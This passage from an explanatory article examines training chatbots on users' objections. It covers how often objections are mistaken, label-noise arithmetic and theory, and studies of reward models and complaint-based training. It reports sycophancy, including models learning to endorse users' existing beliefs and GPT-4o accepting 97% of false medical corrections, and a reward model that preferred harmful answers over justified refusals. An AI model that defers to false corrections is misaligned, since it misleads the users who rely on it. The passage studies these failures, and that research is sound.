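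Checking the standard deadline more carefully would only make the judge more confident in the wrong verdict. The judge would need to know about the exception and realise it might apply. Even then, the right verdict would be "can't tell", since a user in Ohio who had misremembered the deadline could have written the same message.

The case would also be hard to classify with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter. The objection is personal because it depends on where the user lives. But an answer giving both deadlines would have been better for everyone, so the assistant arguably left out something crucial.

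Some experimental evidence suggests that judges do badly when they can't see the user's complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an LLM judge compare answers revised in response to real complaints. The judge saw the conversation that led to the original answer but not the complaint, and it often preferred the revision that hadn't fixed the problem.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues partly blame the judge's preference for polished style. Missing context may also contribute, because without information about what the user needed, a judge has no basis for preferring the answer that provides it. These complaints had all passed a filter meant to select ones that would matter to everyone, so a judge would probably do worse on complaints like the one about the tax deadline.

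A judge that can't see a fact the user knows may count a valid objection as mistaken, which makes the measured share of valid objections too low. If one in ten of the objections that Huang's first judge considered mistaken were valid because of a fact it couldn't see, the true share would be about 38% instead of 31%. The one in ten is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the actual rate.

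A judge can be wrong when its information is older or newer than the conversation. A judge whose training data ended in 2024 might wrongly accept the chatbot's claim about Maduro, while a judge from 2026 might mark a 2023 answer as wrong because the facts have changed since. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise old answers, they tried to avoid the second problem by telling the models to use only information that was available when the user asked.

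Hiding users' replies from graders keeps complaints from influencing their verdicts, but it also hides any private context in the replies. One solution would be to grade each answer twice, first without the reply and then with any relevant facts the user stated in it, such as "I live in Lisbon", but without the complaint itself. The share of verdicts that changed would directly measure how often private context matters. It would miss users who wrote only "that's wrong", and the grader would usually have to trust the facts that other users stated.

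## How much error does this put into training data?

Mistakes about who was right matter most when developers train models on users' replies, because the model can learn those mistakes. The number of mistakes it learns depends on what users object to, what they accept without objection, and how the developer turns their messages into training examples.

### From a reply to a label

Suppose an assistant correctly says that Pretoria is a capital of South Africa, and the user replies, "No, it's Johannesburg." In a simple training pipeline, a language model classifies the reply as negative feedback. The software then labels the answer "bad" without anyone checking whether the user is right, and training makes the assistant less likely to give answers like it.

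Developers can use the labels in several ways. Liu and colleagues tested KTO, a training method that makes answers labelled good more likely and answers labelled bad less likely. They also had a stronger model rewrite the disputed answers and trained on the new versions. Peng and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model, which scores answers and can guide the training of other models.

Developers also have to decide whether to count an answer that drew no clear reaction as approved or leave it out. Peng and colleagues mostly left such answers out. In their sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer and only 1% were positive.

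To find more positive examples, they counted enthusiastic follow-up questions as approval. They also relabelled about 12,310 neutral messages as positive because a similar message within two turns had been positive. This assumption held in 18 of the 20 examples they checked.

Some of their labels may reflect a language model's assessment of the answer rather than the user's. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions let the labelling model rate the answer directly, marking a very good one as positive and a poor one as rejected.

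### False labels in 10,000 answers

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 10% are wrong. Users reply to every answer, and they object to 20.2% of the wrong ones and 7.3% of the right ones, the rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The developer labels an answer bad if the user objected and good otherwise.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled bad | 202 | 657 | 859 |
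| Labelled good | 798 | 8,343 | 9,141 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The 657 right answers labelled bad and the 798 wrong answers labelled good add up to 1,455 false labels, about 15% of the total. About 76% of the "bad" labels are false, compared with 9% of the "good" ones.

A developer who ignored users and labelled every answer good would make only 1,000 mistakes. Objections reduce the number of false labels only if more than half of them are valid. They can still be useful when fewer are valid, because 24% of the disputed answers are wrong compared with 9% of the undisputed ones. But the developer has to treat each objection as evidence that an answer may be wrong, not as proof.

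This count assumes that the software recognises every objection. Suppose instead that it finds 60% of them and mistakes 5% of other messages for objections. That is still better than the small model in Liu and colleagues' test, which was wrong about 70% of the messages it called negative. The number of false labels rises to 1,650:

| Source of the false label | Number |
|---|---|
| The user objected to a right answer | 394 |
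| The software mistook another message for an objection to a right answer | 417 |
| Nobody disputed a wrong answer | 758 |
| The user disputed a wrong answer, but the software missed it | 81 |

Now 972 answers have a "bad" label, and only 161 of them (17%) are wrong. Most messages aren't objections and most answers are right, so even a low rate of false alarms from the software produces hundreds of false labels.

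The next table returns to perfect detection and changes the users or the assistant:

| Assumption | "Bad" labels | Share of "bad" labels that are false | Share of "good" labels that are false | All false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of answers wrong, as above | 859 | 76% | 9% | 1,455 |
| 4% of answers wrong | 782 | 90% | 3% | 1,020 |
| 10% wrong, and users are as careful as Shaw and Nave's participants who received payment and feedback | 1,125 | 62% | 7% | 1,279 |
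| Users and errors as in the WildChat disputes where the assistant contradicted the user | 2,050 | 69% | 26% | 3,449 |

The last row uses the rates from Huang's first judge and unrealistically assumes that every answer contradicts the user. With a better assistant, the total number of false labels falls, but a larger share of the "bad" labels are false. A developer who trains only on disputed answers would therefore get worse data as the assistant improved.

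### Errors that nobody disputes

In most of these examples, wrong answers that users let pass are the largest source of false labels. Potts and Sudhof found something similar in real conversations, using a broader definition of error. They used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations and found them in 62,557. In 79% of those, the user reacted to none of the failures. In 12% the user noticed and reacted, and in the other 9% the user caught some and missed others.

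Users therefore reacted to at least one failure in 21% of the conversations that contained any. This is close to the 20.2% assumed above, but the match is partly coincidence, because many of these failures were not false statements. The most common type was a conversation that ended with the problem unsolved and no complaint, and another common type was a plausible answer to a question the user hadn't quite asked.

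A developer who treated silence as approval would give a "good" label to at least one failed answer in about 55% of all conversations. Many of these users had no chance to object, because most conversations contained only one user message. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that drew no reaction fell from 79% to 50%. Leaving out answers that got no reply would therefore remove many false "good" labels.

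Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is good evidence of progress. The great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost guaranteed because each test consisted of one prompt and one answer, so no user could react.

Errors that users don't dispute also vary by subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often see that something doesn't work. If an AI developer labeled every answer that users didn't dispute as "good", those labels would probably be more reliable for code than for history or medical advice.

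Leaving out undisputed answers avoids these false labels, but then the model learns nothing from errors that users don't notice. The developer also has to depend on explicit praise for "good" labels, which has its own problems. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were praising the assistant for helping with a request it should have refused.

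### Can more data cancel out the errors?

A model can learn from labels that are often false if the errors are random enough. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the standard formula. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-objection rate. Then:

chance of a "bad" label = d × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (d − f) × p

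With Shaw and Nave's rates, this is 7.3% + 12.9% × p. If an assistant gets 10% of questions on one subject wrong and 50% on another, about 8.6% of its answers on the first will be labelled bad and 13.8% on the second. The second number is far too low as an estimate of the error rate, but the two are in the right order. A developer who knows d and f can also work backwards to the error rate:

p = (chance of a "bad" label − f) / (d − f)

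This works only if d is larger than f, meaning that users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Menon and colleagues give an equivalent condition, that the fraction of wrong answers labelled good (79.8% here) and the fraction of right answers labelled bad (7.3%) must add up to less than 100%. They add up to 87.1%, so the labels contain only a little information.

Two further results apply when d and f are the same for every question. A developer who knows the rates can adjust the training objective so that its best solution on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones, a result that *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) credits to earlier work. The developer doesn't need the rates to train a model only to rank wrong answers above right ones, because noisy and clean labels lead to the same best ranking. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted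 Labels* (2019) cites a proof of this.

To estimate a 10% error rate as precisely as with perfect labels, a developer would need about 50 times as many answers labelled by users' objections, or about 190 times as many with the imperfect detector described above. That is feasible for a company with millions of conversations a day, but not for a research team with a few thousand.

### Why the errors don't cancel out

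In Huang's sample, users pushed back on 19.3% of the assistant's correct challenges to their views, but on only 12.2% of its endorsements of wrong views. A developer who treated pushback as proof of a bad answer would penalise correct disagreement more often than false agreement. Huang selected the two groups of conversations differently, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But a model trained on such labels could learn to tell users what they already believe.

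Other useful habits may also attract objections. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that users were more likely to challenge an answer, rather than accept it, if it contained a refusal or disclaimer or attributed its claims to sources. Users were also more likely to ask for evidence after such answers. These are only associations, and an assistant may add disclaimers mainly when its answer is uncertain. But if some of the challenges are unjustified, training on them would teach the assistant to leave out sources and disclaimers.

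Suppose 400 of the 9,000 right answers in the first example are justified refusals or unwelcome facts, and users object to 80% of them. That accounts for 320 of the 657 mistaken objections. The other 337 are objections to about 4% of the remaining 8,600 right answers. The total number of false labels hasn't changed, but the 400 answers look much worse in the data than the assistant's real errors, of which users dispute only about 20%. If the developer collected ten times as much data, users would still object to about 80% of such answers, and the model would learn with more confidence to treat them as errors.

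Correcting for known noise rates is little help here because, according to *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), it requires the rates for each individual example. To know how likely users are to reject a particular true statement, the developer would need to know which rejected statements are true, which is what the labels were supposed to show.

Menon and colleagues proved that the best classifier stays the same even if some examples are more likely than others to be falsely labeled, as long as each example's chance of a false label is below one half and doesn't depend on whether its answer is right or wrong. Objections don't meet these conditions, since users leave about 80% of wrong answers undisputed but dispute only about 7% of right ones. Menon and colleagues also proved that the ranking can stay the same if false labels are most common on borderline cases. This may be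 true of ordinary confusion, but users can also dispute clear facts that they don't want to accept. For example, a user may firmly believe that Johannesburg is a capital of South Africa, even though the case isn't borderline.

### What 572 false labels did to a reward model

Peng and colleagues' reward model provides the best evidence that concentrated errors matter. They corrected about 572 of its 186,000 training examples, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. They also trained a version without this correction and tested both on pairs of responses. The reward model should score the refusal higher when a request is harmful and the helpful answer higher when it is harmless.

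| Version of the 4-billion-parameter reward model | Preferred refusing a harmful request | Preferred helping with a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the relabelled neutral messages | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

The 572 examples were about 0.3% of the data. Without the correction, the reward model scored a harmful answer above a refusal in more than 70% of pairs, much worse than guessing. Its scores on chat, maths and code tests changed by only about one percentage point, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

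The size of the drop is uncertain. Removing both data steps did less harm than removing the refusal correction alone, which suggests that these scores vary a lot between training runs. The corrected model was also less likely to prefer helping with harmless requests. Even so, the result shows that an average noise rate can be very misleading.

Peng and colleagues could find these errors because refusals are easy to recognise. They only needed a model to check whether the assistant had refused and whether the request was harmful. Finding users who wrongly disputed a date or a dose would require checking the facts in every dispute.

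### Does training on complaints work?

Liu and colleagues tested this directly. They trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways on conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In most versions, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the models to learn from. Its prompt contained only the user's original request in some of these versions, and also included the first answer and the complaint in others. Each of these versions used 20,000 conversations.

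They then tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the results for training on WildChat, where higher is better and WildBench scores can be negative:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
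| "Good" and "bad" labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to the same requests, written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The KTO row is the closest test of treating every objection as proof of a bad answer. KTO helped Mistral, which started out very weak, but made little difference to Vicuna on MT-Bench and lowered its WildBench score. When Liu and colleagues used LMSYS-Chat-1M instead, Vicuna's WildBench score fell further, from 26.0 to 21.3.

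The last two rows show what the content of a complaint adds. Including it improved both models' results on MT-Bench but worsened them on WildBench, especially for Mistral. With LMSYS-Chat-1M, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Most of Mistral's improvement over its starting point came from learning from GPT-4o-mini, with or without complaints.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those questions less closely. The training examples could teach the model to guess in this way. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, GPT-4o-mini writes a vegan recipe, and the model learns to give it in response to the original request. The next person to ask for pasta may get a vegan recipe too. Liu and colleagues didn't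 filter out complaints that applied to only one user. More than half of the complaints may have been of that kind, judging by the filter that Don-Yehiya and colleagues later used.

False objections could have the same effect, because GPT-4o-mini may have accepted wrong corrections. The experiment can't separate the effects of false objections, personal objections and messages that the software misread.

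### Are the judges to blame?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) replied that complaints are more useful than they look, and that language models used as judges are biased against answers that use the complaints. In their experiment on real complaints, the larger of two models resolved the issue in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% without it, as judged by an LLM.

But a second judge, which didn't see the complaint, preferred the version written without it in 55.4% of cases for the larger model and 51.8% for the smaller one. Even when only the version written with the complaint had resolved the issue, the judge chose that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

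The experiments with planted errors support the claim that the judge is biased. The complaints in these experiments were valid by design, yet the judge chose the larger model's repaired answer in only 54.6% of decisive cases. The same judge almost always preferred an original answer to a copy with a planted error, so it could detect the errors when nothing else had changed. Revisions written without a complaint tended to improve style more and content less, and the judge seems to have rewarded the better style.

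The results for real complaints are much harder to interpret, because the first judge counted an issue as resolved if the revision did what the user had asked. If a user wrongly insists on Johannesburg, a revision that replaces Pretoria with Johannesburg counts as resolving the issue. The 89% therefore measures how often the model satisfied the complaint, which means correcting an error only if the complaint was valid. If it wasn't, the second judge may have been right to prefer the other answer.

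The first judge's verdicts on real complaints also agreed only weakly with a human's (kappa 0.24), and Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this check an approximation for real data. Since these verdicts determined which cases counted as decisive, some cases were probably counted as decisive by mistake.

The larger model's results suggest this could be serious. The second judge preferred the revision written with the complaint in 34.0% of decisive cases and in 32.5% of all cases. If "decisive" had meant that one answer was fixed and the other wasn't, a competent judge should have preferred the fixed answer much more often in those cases. Either the second judge could barely detect the difference, or the first judge's verdicts were a poor guide to which answer was better. For the smaller model, the gap was wider, at 54% of decisive cases compared with 35% of all cases.

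The evidence for this reply also doesn't come from training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold there, but they only tested models revising answers. A biased judge also doesn't easily explain Liu and colleagues' mixed results, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and training on complaints improved scores on one of them. A bias towards polish could explain both results only if it affected scores more on long, difficult questions, which is possible but untested.

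The two studies are compatible if complaints contain useful information but make poor labels. A model can use a complaint to find what to recheck and then assess whether the user is right, but it can't do this when the complaint is reduced to a "bad" label.

### Good results from noisy complaints

Peng and colleagues had more success than Liu and colleagues, using heavier filtering and a different method. They discarded neutral messages and sorted the remaining feedback into four levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. They also removed conversations that depended on outside documents, web searches or running code, which would have excluded many objections based on private context.

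Their reward model estimates the chance that a user's reaction would be above each of the three lower levels, and adds these chances to get a score:

score = 1 + P(above level 1) + P(above level 2) + P(above level 3)

An answer certain to be rejected scores 1, and one certain to satisfy the user scores 4. Because the model predicts a probability, a few false labels lower an answer's score but don't reduce it to 1.

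The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a test of whether reward models can ignore superficial style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a general test, it scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best model. Training Llama-3.1-8B with Peng and colleagues' reward model raised its average score on six tests from 58.1 to 62.6, while training it with a conventional reward model raised the average to 60.4. The gains included school maths problems, which have definite answers, so flattering an LLM judge can't explain all of the improvement.

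Training on users' reactions can work even if most factual objections are mistaken, because most complaints aren't factual disputes. Peng and colleagues' own check suggests that about 90% of complaints were about answers that were poor in some way. However, some labels came from the labelling model's assessment of the answer, so the results only partly test what a model can learn from users' reactions.

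Peng and colleagues got better reward models from the same amount of data when the conversations came from ten times as many users. This is consistent with individual users' quirks cancelling out. Errors that many users share, such as complaining about justified refusals, wouldn't cancel out.

### Learning without "good" and "bad" labels

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labels altogether. Their method shows a model the conversation up to an answer, together with the user's next message, and measures how likely the model would now be to write each word of that answer. Training then makes words that became less likely rarer, and words that became more likely more common. For each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), the signal is:

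signal = log(probability after seeing the reply / probability before seeing it)

For example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet and complains when the assistant replies with a full sentence. With the complaint in the model's context, the extra words become less likely, so training discourages them and not the "yes". A single "bad" label would count against the whole answer.

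Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 random WildChat conversations:

| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
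| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, but even random conversations did little harm. By contrast, training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate all the assistant's answers as if they were good lowered its general chat score from 37.9 to 18.9. The answers came from older models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

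The method needs no software to detect objections, which removes one source of error. When the user's reply was unrelated to the answer, such as a sum after a request for an email, the signal was close to zero. It was sometimes slightly positive, so a wrong answer could gain a little if the user changed the subject.

Mistaken objections are still a problem. If a user insists on Johannesburg and the model still assigns Pretoria a high probability, the training signal should be small and do little damage. If the model accepts the false correction, Pretoria becomes less likely and training discourages the right answer. The instructions make acceptance more likely because they tell the model to use the user's message to guide its answer. The amount of noise therefore depends on how readily the model accepts false corrections. GPT-4o accepted 97% of them in Lopez and colleagues' medical experiment.

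Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the model's instructions for interpreting what users say. One such principle could be to check whether an objection is true before learning from it, but they haven't tested this.
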